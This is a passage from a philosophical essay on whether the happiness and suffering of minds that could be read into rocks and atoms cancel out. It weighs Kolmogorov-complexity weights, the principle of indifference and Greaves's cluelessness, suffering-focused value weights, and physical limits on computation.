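and Oesterheld adds this up over every pattern at every time, rocks included. He relies on meaningless patterns having high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same value and so make no difference to any decision. The rocks would then drop out without having to cancel. But he doesn't prove that the probabilities come out this way, and even a tiny remaining probability on other utility functions would still count.

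Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, makes the weight depend on who is valuing. For someone whose brain is in state a, another mind-state b gets a weight of 2 to the power −K(b|a), up to a constant factor, where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a. Minds that resemble one's own therefore weigh more. Leuenberger wants to use these weights to decide whether it is more rational to be an egoist or a utilitarian. Applied to a rock, they might lead two people to disagree about whether its happiness outweighs its misery. If a shorter program can produce a happy mind than a miserable one when given a cheerful mind, a cheerful person would give more weight to happy interpretations of the rock, and a miserable person might give more weight to miserable ones. Leuenberger expects most "dead" strings of bits,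 which aren't like minds, to have insignificantly small utilities, and sets them aside, though a future superintelligence might take them into account.

A later essay, *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021), treats 2⁻ᴷ as a quantity of consciousness. In its main thought experiment, a scientist scans a philosopher's brain and accurately simulates the philosopher in a simulated room. Neither can tell which is the original. If the original leaves by the red door, there is a large reward, but if the copy does, it will die under torture. Leuenberger tells the philosopher to compare the lengths of the programs needed to produce the experience in each case. The program has to generate the history of the universe, find the mind in it, work out from the physical events what the mind is computing, and derive the experience from the computation. In a brain, the movements of electric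 charge are already close to the neural computation, but in a simulation the program must also work through layers of software. If that takes only 20 extra bits, the philosopher is about a million times more likely to be the original than the copy. Leuenberger expects the difference to be far more than 20 bits, so the philosopher takes the red door.

By this measure the simulation is also far less conscious than the brain, although both work in the same way, so equal functioning doesn't imply equal weight. But a rock's suffering interpretation and its happy counterpart share the same rock, so generating the universe and finding the rock take the same number of bits for both. Any difference in weight comes from the two later stages, which lead from the molecules to a computation and from the computation to an experience.

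### Why would a mind that is hard to specify matter less?

In an online exchange, Matt Goldenberg asked why anyone should care less about a mind because it takes more bits to specify. If a computation that someone reads into the sand on a beach feels as much pain as a person does, Goldenberg argued, the difficulty of describing it shouldn't make its pain matter less. Goldenberg thought that giving such minds less weight would make sense only if they were literally less conscious.

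Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that people usually come to prefer simple interpretations while working on other problems, such as how to predict the future from the past, how to reason about one's own place in the world, and how to compare infinite universes. That work led to a theory called UDASSA, which Dai originated and has since rejected. It treats each moment of experience as a random draw, and each extra bit needed to specify an experience makes it half as likely. Anyone who accepts something like this for independent reasons will give joke interpretations little weight, because extracting an experience from a wall takes many more bits than extracting one from a brain.

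Another participant argued for the discount, saying that what a mind runs on shouldn't affect its moral status, so every computable mapping from the world to a mind should count. But we can only compare worlds if the total is finite, so a mapping's weight must shrink exponentially with the length of the program that computes it. The participant added that the weight depends on how hard it is to pick the mind out of the world, not on how complicated the mind is. On this view the weight generalises the number of copies. If a world contains 1,024 copies of a mind instead of one, finding a copy takes about ten fewer bits, so the weight is about 1,024 times as great.

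Goldenberg wanted to test the idea by asking minds of different complexities about their experiences. The reply was that the result would depend on how one contacted them. Someone who only talks to people will miss most of the minds, while a device elaborate enough to converse with the sand would itself supply most of the mind.

The need for a finite total is a good reason for some discount. There are up to 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so weights that shrank much more slowly than 2⁻ⁿ would add up to infinity. But it is no reason to expect the two members of a pair to have equal weight. Doubling the weight of every happy interpretation would at most double a finite total, which would still be finite. A general preference for simplicity also does not settle whether happy minds or suffering minds are simpler to pick out.

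### How far apart a pair can be

Simplicity weights do put a limit on the difference within a pair, provided there is a general recipe for turning one member into the other. Suppose a single fixed procedure, c bits long, turns any interpretation i into its counterpart i*, and turns i* back into i. One way to state i* is to state i and add the procedure, so

K(i*) ≤ K(i) + c.

By the same reasoning, K(i) ≤ K(i*) + c. The description lengths therefore differ by at most c bits, and the weights by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. If i takes 1,000 bits and c is 10, then i* takes between 990 and 1,010 bits, and one may weigh up to 1,024 times as much as the other. Leuenberger uses a similar step to show that two ways of defining the probability of a mind-state agree up to a constant factor.

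A constant factor hardly matters for distinguishing a rock from a brain, where the description lengths may differ by millions of bits, but it matters a great deal for whether the two counterparts balance exactly. Let r be the heavier weight divided by the lighter one. If the two minds are equally intense, the pair's net welfare is (r − 1)/(r + 1) times its gross welfare.

| Difference in description length | Weight ratio r | Net as a share of gross |
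|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 0% |
| 1 bit | 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 60% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 93.9% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 99.8% |

If the two counterparts differ by ten bits, the lighter one's weight is negligible. Ten bits is only slightly more than the eight that computers usually use to store one letter.

The choice of programming language can affect which counterpart carries more weight. If a language has a short command for pain and none for pleasure, suffering interpretations will have shorter descriptions in it, and the reverse is true if it has a short command only for pleasure. Description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but this is again only an upper bound, so the lengths need not be equal. Leuenberger acknowledges that the constants are unknown and suggests settling them by agreeing on one basic mechanism for computing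 descriptions.

Defenders of simplicity weights can point out that scientists who prefer simple hypotheses also have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity, and they do well enough. In a sufficiently odd language, the simplest way to continue a long row of zeros might be with a one. But anyone who predicted a one would discover the mistake within a few digits, while no further evidence will show someone that they have given too much weight to the suffering in a rock. Leuenberger concedes that experiments can't refute theories of this kind, and that the only observation available is one's own present state of mind. So if the choice of language biases the weights, evidence won't correct the bias.

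Leuenberger does give one reason to prefer one sign over the other. A critic might invert everyone's utilities except their own, and Leuenberger replies that such a utility function would be more complex than one that treats everybody alike, because it would have to specify whom to exempt. But this reply doesn't work against inverting every mind's utility at once, which exempts nobody and adds only the few bits needed to write a minus sign.

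### A small tilt across many atoms

Take the earlier figures of 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and suppose each has a gross welfare of 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's. Together they have a gross welfare of 10¹⁰ people. If suffering outweighs happiness by the same ratio in every atom, r = 1 + ε with ε very small, then the net welfare is about ε/2 of the gross, or

10¹⁰ × ε/2.

For this to be less than one person's worth, ε must be less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a difference in description length of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. (Description lengths can differ by a fraction of a bit if one adds up the weights of all the programs that yield an interpretation instead of using only the shortest.) A difference of one bit would leave net suffering equal to that of 3.3 billion people.

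Random imbalances between the counterparts matter far less than a consistent bias in one direction. Suppose each atom's net welfare is either +10⁻⁷⁰ or −10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's, with equal probability and independently of the other atoms. The sum of N such values is typically about √N times the size of one value. For 10⁸⁰ atoms, the net welfare is therefore about 10⁴⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ of a person's, even though no single atom is balanced. But the two probabilities must be almost exactly equal. If the chance of suffering is 0.5 + δ, the expected net suffering is 2δ × 10¹⁰ times one person's, so δ must be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to keep it under one person's worth.

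Hydrogen atoms are all alike, and anyone who weighs their interpretations will use the same language for each. If one atom's shortest suffering interpretation is slightly shorter than its happy counterpart, the same will be true of the next atom. Atoms differ in position and motion, so a long interpretation that depends on those details may come out happy in one atom and suffering in another. But short interpretations have most of the weight, and they barely depend on such details. A tilt in the same direction across atoms is therefore more realistic than one that varies from atom to atom.

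These figures depend on how much gross welfare each atom has. If it were 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person's, the tilt would have to be below 2 × 10⁻²⁰. At 10⁻⁸⁵, all the atoms together would have a hundred-thousandth of a person's gross welfare, so they would not need to balance.

### Symmetric weights cancel people too

One could remove the imbalance by constructing a mirror image of a description language, in which every program that stated an interpretation now states its counterpart, and averaging the weights from the two languages. An interpretation and its counterpart would then have exactly equal weight, however many atoms there are. For example, if a suffering interpretation has a weight of 0.006 in the original language and its counterpart has 0.002, the mirror language reverses the two figures, and the average is 0.004 for each.

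But the averaging applies to brains as well as rocks. Suppose that w(p,i) = w(p,i*) for every interpretation of every system, and that i* always has the opposite value to i. Then

Σᵢ w(p,i) · V(c(p,i)) = −Σᵢ w(p,i*) · V(c(p,i*)).

The sum on the right runs over all the counterparts, which are the same interpretations in a different order, so it equals the sum on the left. The value of p therefore equals its own negative and must be zero, whatever p is. Suppose p is someone passing a kidney stone. The natural reading of their brain as a mind in agony has a weight of 0.9, and the reading on which they are in bliss has practically none. Averaging gives each reading a weight of 0.45, so the person's agony has no net value. Exact symmetry makes O zero along with M, which leaves no reason to build the clinic or the library.

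To preserve the welfare of ordinary people, one reading in the pair must have more weight than the other when the system is a brain. But the features that give the agony reading its extra weight, such as simplicity or predictive success, can also vary between the two readings of a rock, and there is no general reason for them to be exactly equal there. If the weights depend on simplicity, the same c-bit procedure converts an interpretation into its counterpart for both brains and rocks. If c is 1, the bliss reading has at least half the weight of the agony reading, so at most a third of the person's agony is left. If c is 30, almost all the agony can remain, but the weights of a rock's two readings may then also differ by a factor of up to about a billion. If c were small enough to guarantee that the weights balance among the atoms to two parts in ten billion, no more than one part in ten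 billion of anybody's pain or pleasure would remain.

The counterparts in a rock might still happen to be much closer in weight than the bound requires. But to argue that they cancel, we need a reason to think their weights are that close, and that reason can't also apply to brains.

### Balancing only the joke interpretations

Perhaps welfare cancels out in rocks but not in people because rocks have only joke interpretations as minds, while brains have natural ones. The joke interpretations would balance among themselves, while a natural interpretation would keep whatever tilt it has towards happiness or suffering. This has some appeal, because in a joke interpretation the physical system contributes nothing to the supposed mind, so nothing about the rock can favour suffering over happiness.

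Anyone who takes this position has to say which interpretations are jokes. According to a passage quoted in a comment on the forum essay *Abandoning Functionalism*, the claim that a chess-playing computation is equivalent to a waterfall simulation has content only if we can translate between the two using a method of computation too weak to solve the chess problem by itself. Joke interpretations fail this test because the translation itself does the computation. But Almond's self-encrypting mind is a problem for any sharp line between joke interpretations and real ones. If the mind is in pain, at some step of the encryption its pain would go from counting in full to counting for nothing, because a happy counterpart that had too little weight to matter a moment earlier would suddenly have equal weight.

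A Bayesian version avoids the sharp line, and it also avoids cancelling people. The idea is to use the mirror-image trick only on the prior, so that an interpretation and its counterpart start out level, and let the likelihood separate them. In a brain, the agony reading predicts what happens next and the bliss reading doesn't, so their weights end up far apart. In a rock, neither reading predicts anything, so they stay level. Oesterheld's framework makes this especially clear, because every utility function u has an exact opposite, −u. If both have the same prior probability, the pair contributes an amount proportional to

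[P(pattern | u) − P(pattern | −u)] · u(h).

The first probability is much larger than the second for an animal that pursues u, but the two are equal for a pattern that serves u and −u equally well, so that pair cancels.

Oesterheld doesn't propose a symmetric prior, and someone who adopts one mainly because it makes the welfare in rocks cancel out is assuming much of what the cancellation argument was supposed to prove. Even with such a prior, a rock's welfare cancels exactly only if the rock serves every goal and its opposite equally well, and it probably doesn't. An agent who likes rocks has more reason to place one than an agent who dislikes them, so the presence of a rock is slight evidence for the goals that rocks promote. Those goals also tend to do better in a history that contains the rock. The sum for every rock would then be slightly positive, though the effect may be minute.

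Joke interpretations are very long, but that doesn't make their weights equal either. If a suffering interpretation takes 1,000,000 bits and its counterpart takes 1,000,010, their lengths differ by a thousandth of one per cent, but the first weighs 1,024 times as much. The rock contributes nothing to the computation, so the program has to specify the whole mind. Which interpretation weighs more therefore depends on whether a suffering mind is easier to describe than a happy one.

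Joke interpretations a million bits long may not need to balance. A weight of 2 to the power −1,000,000 is about 10 to the power −301,030, and multiplying it by 10⁸⁰ atoms still leaves practically nothing. The number of systems would be much larger if we counted every possible collection of atoms separately, but picking out one collection takes bits, and in Leuenberger's scheme those bits lower its weight.

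That leaves the short interpretations of simple processes, which aren't jokes. Tomasik gives the example of a very crude definition of reinforcement, in which a system that does something goes on to do it to a greater degree. A falling ball meets this definition without contrivance, since it falls and then falls faster. A ball that hits the ground after five seconds and stays there meets it only if we define its behaviour as "falling before five seconds or lying on the ground afterwards", which is a joke interpretation.

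Suppose this crude reinforcement is very slightly good, and its opposite, doing something less and less, is very slightly bad. A ball thrown straight up and caught at the same height slows down for half its flight and speeds up for the other half, so if the two descriptions are equally simple, the good and the bad are equal. A ball that rolls off a shelf only speeds up until it lands. Even if speeding up and slowing down have equal weight, the total amount of each in the universe depends on what its matter happens to be doing, so the totals need not be equal.

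## What follows from not knowing the balance

Nobody has compared all the matter that speeds up with all the matter that slows down, let alone weighed every short interpretation of every atom. So nobody knows whether matter contains more happiness or more suffering. According to the argument from ignorance, this needn't affect anyone's decisions, because the expected value of matter's welfare is zero.

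Tomasik's 2006 email shows why someone might want this result. According to Reducing Suffering, he had just come across panpsychism in a paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. If there is any chance that, for example, every chunk of matter bigger than 1,000 cubic centimetres is conscious, nonliving minds outweigh living ones by many orders of magnitude, and a person who maximises expected welfare would have to attend to almost nothing else. An expected effect of zero could avoid this conclusion, and Tomasik suggested it tentatively, writing "Maybe one might make the argument". Arepo, who was more confident that ignorance justifies assuming equal expected value, argued that if plants or grains of sand feel pain that serves no evolutionary function, nobody can predict how, why or in what form they feel it.

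Tomasik, who has since rejected this argument, suspects that it reflects motivated stopping, in which people stop looking for reasons once the sum comes to zero because they don't want to discover that they should spend their lives helping atoms instead of animals. Yet his own estimate is similar to Arepo's. He thinks that, as a typical person would judge it, happiness is about as likely to outweigh suffering in fundamental physics as the reverse.

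Even if happiness and suffering are equally likely to be greater, the expected value may not be zero, because it also depends on the size of the difference. If there is a 50% chance that happiness exceeds suffering by 1 and a 50% chance that suffering exceeds happiness by 3, the expected value is −1. It is exactly zero only if every possible surplus of happiness is as likely as an equal surplus of suffering, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

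### The principle of indifference

The usual support for such a symmetry is the principle of indifference. If several possibilities exclude each other and you have no more reason to believe one than another, you should give them equal probability. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to land should put the chance of heads at one half.

But the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) imagines drawing a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. If we treat the possibilities as equally likely, the chance of red is one half when they are "red" and "not red", but 1/n when they are n separate colours.

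The same thing happens with the balance in matter. Take the earlier figure for the gross welfare of all the hydrogen atoms, 10¹⁰ people's worth. One person treats every way of splitting this total between happiness and suffering as equally likely, and gets an expected net welfare of zero. Another thinks about the ratio r of suffering to happiness, and treats every value of r from 0 to 2 as equally likely. Suffering is again as likely to be the greater as the lesser. But the net welfare as a share of the gross is

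(1 − r)/(1 + r),

which is +100% when r is 0 and only −33% when r is 2. Its average over the whole range is ln 3 − 1, or about 9.9%, so the second person expects a surplus of happiness equal to that of 986 million people. A third person, who turns the ratio upside down and measures happiness against suffering, expects an equally large surplus of suffering. All three started from having no idea which was greater.

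According to Greaves, many philosophers have concluded from puzzles like the book that the principle of indifference is false. She thinks that goes too far. The analysis of medical trials usually starts from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, so people who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following their doctors' advice. Some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody can yet say exactly what the restriction is. We can recognise the cases where indifference is justified by a precise symmetry between the possibilities, as with the two sides of the coin.

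### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's own subject is the distant effects of ordinary actions. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which affects which children they conceive and everything those children do. These effects will almost certainly be far larger than the good of helping her. They won't actually cancel, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero, but they do cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

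Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think one action would have systematically better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The two dictator stories are the same story with the words swapped, but the arguments for overpopulation and underpopulation rest on different reasons. So the principle of indifference doesn't apply, and we can't treat the two sides as equally likely to be right just because the debate is unresolved.

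In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) thinks Greaves's test for simple cluelessness is too strict, because even helping an old lady makes some unforeseen effects more likely, such as befriending her or falling in love with her son. Friederich suggests requiring only that we have no reason to expect either action's unforeseen effects to be substantially better. For example, a traveller hurrying to catch a boat comes to a fork with no signpost. Only one road leads to the harbour, but the traveller has no reason to think it is one rather than the other. The forum essay *Consequentialism and cluelessness* requires even less. It argues that someone who expects to save a child's life can ignore the possibility that the child's descendants will include a dictator without appealing to a principle of indifference, because nobody has yet given a reason to revise the estimate.

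Others doubt that there are any simple cases. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that a simple case often turns out to be complex on closer examination. An old lady might tell her grandchildren about a kind stranger, and they might grow up to give more to charity, which would raise all the questions about bed nets and population again.

### Reasons for a tilt

The choice between the clinic and the library looks like a simple case as far as stray atoms are concerned. We can imagine that moving a particular brick makes its molecules slightly happier, but just as easily that leaving it in place does. If actions affected matter only in this way, Arepo's principle would be defensible.

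People have, however, offered reasons to expect the overall balance of happiness and suffering to tilt one way. Several of these reasons start from the difference between avoiding and seeking. Tomasik (2013), in *Why organisms have suffering and happiness*, suggests that animals feel pain because there are things they need to avoid, such as fire, and pleasure because there are things they need to seek, such as food. Very crude versions of avoiding and seeking occur in physics, where an electron moves away from another electron and towards a proton. Tomasik gives even odds because he thinks processes resembling aversion and seeking should roughly balance, at least before we look into it.

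Counting the pairs of charges that attract and repel supports this, but only if every pair counts equally. A neutral lump with n protons and n electrons has n(n − 1) pairs that repel each other electrically and n² that attract. With two of each, that makes 2 repelling pairs and 4 attracting ones, but with a million of each the two numbers differ by only one part in a million. However, the force is stronger at short distances, and in a stable atom opposite charges are on the whole closer together than like ones. Atoms couldn't hold together unless attraction outweighed repulsion. Gravity between lumps of ordinary matter only attracts. If moving towards something is good and moving away is bad, the balance in matter seems to lean towards happiness.

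But attraction may not be good. Tomasik also suggests that any net force might show that a particle is dissatisfied with its state and trying to change it. Attraction and repulsion would then both be forms of suffering, which is close to the view of some Buddhists that all striving is suffering, and of the philosopher Schopenhauer, who saw even gravity and electricity as an endless will. However, most of the atoms in a rock stay close to an equilibrium where the forces on them cancel out, which by the same reasoning would be contentment. Tomasik wonders whether matter on the whole prefers to spread out and calm down, as it will when the universe cools. Pleasant states may also need more organisation than unpleasant ones, as a working machine needs more than a broken one, in which case minds found more or less at random would mostly be unhappy.

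None of these reasons is strong, but none has a matching reason on the other side. The prevalence of attraction is a fact about physics, whereas the claim that attraction is a kind of craving is an interpretation of that fact, and it is hard to see how to weigh one against the other. This fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness. With so much at stake, even weak reasons are enough to make a difference. Someone who thought that reasons this weak amount to no reasons at all would be back in the position of the traveller at the fork.

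### From the balance to the choice

Suppose that the 10¹⁰ people's worth of welfare in matter is either all happiness or all suffering. If the odds are 50–50, the expected value of M is zero. If they are 51–49 in favour of suffering, it is

0.49 × 10¹⁰ − 0.51 × 10¹⁰ = −2 × 10⁸,

the equivalent of 200 million people suffering. If the real imbalance is never more than 1% of the gross, the same odds still give −2 million. Hardly anyone could say with a straight face that their credence in net suffering in hydrogen is 50% and definitely not 51%.

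Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases a rational person has a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the range for net suffering is 40% to 60%. Suppose also that the clinic is ahead of the library by 20 counting only people, but that building it would add a ten-millionth to the gross welfare in matter, or 1,000 people's worth, with the same unknown sign. The expected effect on matter is then anywhere from +200 to −200, so the clinic's lead is anywhere from +220 to −180. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. Under the most lenient, either choice is permissible because neither is worse on every probability in the range. Under the strictest, neither choice is permissible because each is worse on some probabilities in the range. Under the third, it is indeterminate which choice is permissible, and Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel. She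 also takes seriously the reply that one should just settle on one probability and act on it.

This example depends on the clinic changing the amount of welfare in matter. An expected value of −200 million for M is no reason to act if no action changes M. Conversely, suppose M is equally likely to be +10¹⁰ or −10¹⁰, so that its expected value is zero, and a treatment removes a millionth of any suffering in matter without changing any happiness. If matter is happy, the treatment does nothing, and if it is suffering, the treatment does as much good as relieving 10,000 people. Its expected effect is +5,000. So the expected value of M doesn't determine the expected effect of an action on it.

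Ignorance may also be temporary. Suppose people could add a millionth to the welfare in matter, whether that welfare was good or bad, without harming anyone else. At even odds, adding it has an expected value of zero. If they could first find out whether matter was happy, they would add to it only if it was, and the expected value would be half of 10,000, or 5,000. Even an investigation that was right only 60% of the time would be worth 1,000. Half of the time its result would be "happy", which would make the odds 60–40 and give adding an expected value of 2,000. If nothing people did could change M, the investigation would be worth nothing.

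The forum essay *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* argues, in discussing bed nets, that cluelessness matters in practice only if the long-term consequences matter more than the short-term ones and people can make real progress on predicting them. For matter, it is easy to argue that the stakes are large, but progress is more doubtful. Physicists can measure the attraction in a lump of iron, but no measurement would show whether attraction feels good.

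Tomasik doesn't think there is a hidden fact of this kind to find. He regards panpsychism as a moral attitude towards physical processes, not something true or false, so he would be uncertain about what to value even if he knew all the physics. Uncertainty about values is harder to average over. Suppose you give equal weight to a view on which all matter counts for 100 times as much as humanity and one on which it counts for a hundredth as much. If you measure in units of humanity, matter is worth about 50 on average, but if you measure in units of matter, humanity is worth about 50 on average. The choice of unit therefore decides which one counts for more. Without an agreed way to convert between the two views, the matter term has no definite expected value, zero or otherwise.

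### If suffering counts for more

Some people count a unit of suffering k times as much as a unit of happiness, with k greater than 1. For them, matter that contains equal amounts H of each has a value of

H − kH = (1 − k)H.

Suppose there are 5 × 10⁹ people's worth of happiness (H) and an equal amount of suffering. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness (k = 2), the total is −5 × 10⁹. For the total to be zero, happiness would have to make up two-thirds of the combined unweighted amount.

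Ignorance doesn't help someone with k = 2 either. If they think "all happiness" and "all suffering" are equally likely, the expected value is again −5 × 10⁹, and they would need to be two-thirds confident of happiness to get zero. They might instead apply the principle of indifference directly to the weighted total, so that its expected value is zero. But then it can't also be zero for their neighbour with k = 1 unless they both expect no suffering in matter at all. Let S be the amount of suffering and H the amount of happiness, which no longer have to be equal. If the expected values of H − S and H − 2S are both zero, so is their difference, which is the expected value of S.

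Another essay on the Reducing Suffering website distinguishes whether extreme suffering is stronger than extreme happiness from whether it is more important. If a burn is a more intense experience than any pleasure, V already includes that, and k shouldn't count it again. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, asks whether equal quantities of good and bad contribute equally to how well a life goes, and then whether equal quantities of ill-being and well-being contribute equally to moral value. k combines the weights from both stages, so someone who doubled the bad at each would have a k of 4.

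Some theories have no finite k. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) examines an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being could compensate for it. The first premise is that some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living. The second is that adding any number of happy lives makes things worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. So for any happy population, there is some number of slightly bad lives that would make adding both groups bad overall. The terrible population is worse than those slightly bad lives, so adding it with the happy population would also be bad overall, however large the happy population is.

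It isn't obvious how this applies to a rock, because a rock's agonies are intense but have very low weights. If a low weight works like a low intensity, the agonies are only slightly bad experiences, and on Mogensen's first premise no number of them would be as bad as the terrible population. If it works like a small number of copies, or a small probability, they are still agonies. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes lexical views, on which the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else. If the agonies are still agonies, someone with such a view would have to say the matter term is bad however much happiness the rock contains, unless they ignore weights below some threshold.

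A negative total doesn't affect any decision if no one can change H, because (1 − k)H is then fixed too. But for anyone with k above 1, the total can change even when happiness and suffering are exactly equal. Suppose an action creates more matter, with 1,000 extra units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. With k = 1 the total doesn't change, but with k = 2 it falls by 1,000. Someone with k above 1 would therefore want less matter, or less activity in it, if that were possible.

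Tomasik gives suffering more weight than most people do, so he worries about spreading concern for the welfare of matter. The majority might decide that physics was happy on balance and try to make more of it. Even odds about the present balance don't reassure him, because he thinks the more ways there are to alter physical processes, the more likely it is that at least one would produce net happiness by the majority's standards, and they would then have a reason to expand it. On the other hand, if physics were bad even by their standards, publicity could lead them to reduce it. His own essay publicises the issue, and he says in it that he can't tell which consideration is stronger.

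## Can physical action change the total?

Tomasik's worry about publicity makes sense only if a future civilisation could raise or lower the welfare in physics. If nobody can, the invariance argument succeeds, whether that welfare is positive or negative overall. Leuenberger's general rule is that agents can ignore anything whose utility their actions don't influence, even if such things make up most of what exists. But he claims only that the utility of dead matter is too difficult to influence at present, and the invariance argument requires that nobody could ever influence it.

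It helps to split M into an amount and an average. Let X be how much a piece of matter counts for, and let v be the average value of its weakly implemented minds per unit of X. Then

M = X₁v₁ + X₂v₂ + …,

with one term for each piece. A conservation law could fix the total of X, but, as with the thousand units of experience that could divide between happiness and suffering in different ways, it wouldn't stop people from changing v.

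### A block of silicon

Tomasik's formula on Reducing Suffering gives each physical system one unit of weight, so X is 1 for a block of silicon whatever anyone does to it. Suppose its interpretations have an average value of 0. An engineer then builds the block into a computer that runs an emulation of a contented person, meaning a detailed simulation of that person's brain. The emulation takes up 0.001 of the weight and has a value of +100, while the other interpretations still average 0. The block is now worth

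0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

The weight still adds up to 1, but welfare has risen by 0.1. The whole gain is in O, because the computer runs the person under a natural interpretation. M remains 0.

If the block's interpretations average −0.1 at the start, the finished computer is worth

0.999 × (−0.1) + 0.001 × 100 = −0.0999 + 0.1 = 0.0001.

O has again risen by 0.1, and M has risen from −0.1 to −0.0999 because the person has displaced a thousandth of the weight on the faint minds. In general, if an ordinary mind of value V takes a weight w from interpretations whose average value is v, O changes by wV and M by −wv. Here the change in M is a thousandth of the change in O, so ignoring it makes little difference. The change in M would matter if the faint minds were on average nearly as badly off as the person is well off.

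This assumes that the emulation takes its weight evenly from the other interpretations and leaves their average alone. But making a computer involves melting the silicon, adding other elements and running a current through it, any of which might change v. If the average of the other interpretations fell from −0.1 to −0.3, M would fall to 0.999 × (−0.3) = −0.2997. That loss of about 0.2 is twice the person's gain, even though the total weight stayed the same.

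A fixed weight per system also makes M depend on what counts as a system. If the engineer snaps the block in two, and each half now counts as a system but the whole no longer does, the total weight doubles, and so does M. Tomasik's convention of counting every subset avoids this, but it counts each atom many times. Weighting by a physical quantity such as mass avoids both problems because the halves together have the same mass as the whole.

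### Energy and particles

Energy looks like the most promising candidate for X because physics seems to guarantee that nobody can create or destroy it, and Tomasik has suggested it more than once. People can move energy around. Boiling a kettle, for example, increases the energy in the kitchen and decreases it at the power station. These transfers are also tiny compared with the energy matter has because of its mass, which is mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for a kilogram. Warming a one-kilogram rock from 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, to 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, takes about 10⁵ joules, which raises the rock's energy by about a trillionth.

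The guarantee is weaker for the universe as a whole. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that, in a region that expands with space, the energy of matter stays roughly constant but the energy of radiation does not. Expansion stretches light to longer wavelengths, which have less energy. When stars fuse hydrogen, about 0.7% of its mass becomes radiation. If the universe then doubles in scale, that radiation loses half its energy, equivalent to 0.35% of the original mass. A civilisation that prevented stars from burning would therefore preserve energy that would otherwise be lost. If all the hydrogen held 10¹⁰ people's worth of welfare, 0.35% would be 35 million people's worth.

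The energy measure has to leave gravity out, and people can then change the total, though only slightly and slowly. If X included gravity, the lost energy could be counted as going into the gravitational field. But Lloyd also notes that the universe's gravitational energy is negative and equal in size to the energy of its matter, so the universe's X would be zero, which is no more plausible as a measure of how much sentience it contains.

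Whether physical action can change the total depends on which particles are counted. No ordinary activity changes the combined number of protons and neutrons, though a black hole can swallow them and evaporate without returning them. Photons are easy to make, and an ordinary light bulb emits around 10¹⁹ every second. The number of atoms falls when stars fuse hydrogen, because four hydrogen atoms make one helium atom. If every atom counts equally, fusing all the universe's hydrogen would remove three-quarters of its X.

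### Distinguishable states and operations

For a functionalist, how much a thing computes seems more relevant than how much it weighs. Two quantum states are distinct, or orthogonal, if a measurement could always tell them apart. A state is generally a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy above the lowest level. An isolated atom of definite energy has only one hand, so it never moves to a distinct state. If a system has two equal hands with energies 0 and 2E, its average energy is E, and the second hand turns 2E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. After h/4E seconds, that hand has made half a turn and the system has reached a distinct state.

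Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that no state with the same average energy can get there sooner. Let pₙ be the share of the state at energy Eₙ, and write ħ for h/2π. The state at time t is distinct from the first only if the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and the sum of pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero. Now for every x ≥ 0,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

If we put x = Eₙt/ħ and average over the shares, the cosine and sine terms become zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So t is at least h/4E.

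Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counts each such change as one logical operation. The most that a kilogram of matter can perform is then

4mc²/h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The limit is the same for a laptop and a rock of equal mass. It doesn't depend on how many processors share the work, and Lloyd gets the same figure for a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole. If X were this limit, people could change X only as much as they can change energy.

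However, the limit is far above what rocks and laptops reach. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, organised as well as possible into a computer, would manage about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, because most of its energy is in the mass of its particles. *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit* (Sönnerborn, 2025) shows that a system must be spread over just two energy levels to reach the limit. A warm rock in thermal equilibrium has some probability of being at every level, so it never reaches the limit.

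People change the actual rate of operations whenever they switch on a machine. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025), a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, so a laptop drawing 50 watts could perform up to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. It performs none when it is off. Its Lloyd limit, however, is practically the same whether it is on or off, and the limit doesn't change when a person dies either. A measure of how much welfare matter contains ought to depend on what the matter is doing, not only on what it could do, as the limit does.

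*On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* closes this gap by identifying a system's energy with the rate of its low-level computing. On that proposal, the rock computes as fast as the laptop, and Lloyd similarly describes most of the universe as "computing" its own evolution. But a corpse also computes as fast as a living body, so anyone who accepts the proposal has to explain the difference in welfare entirely through v. Conservation of energy then does not keep M constant.

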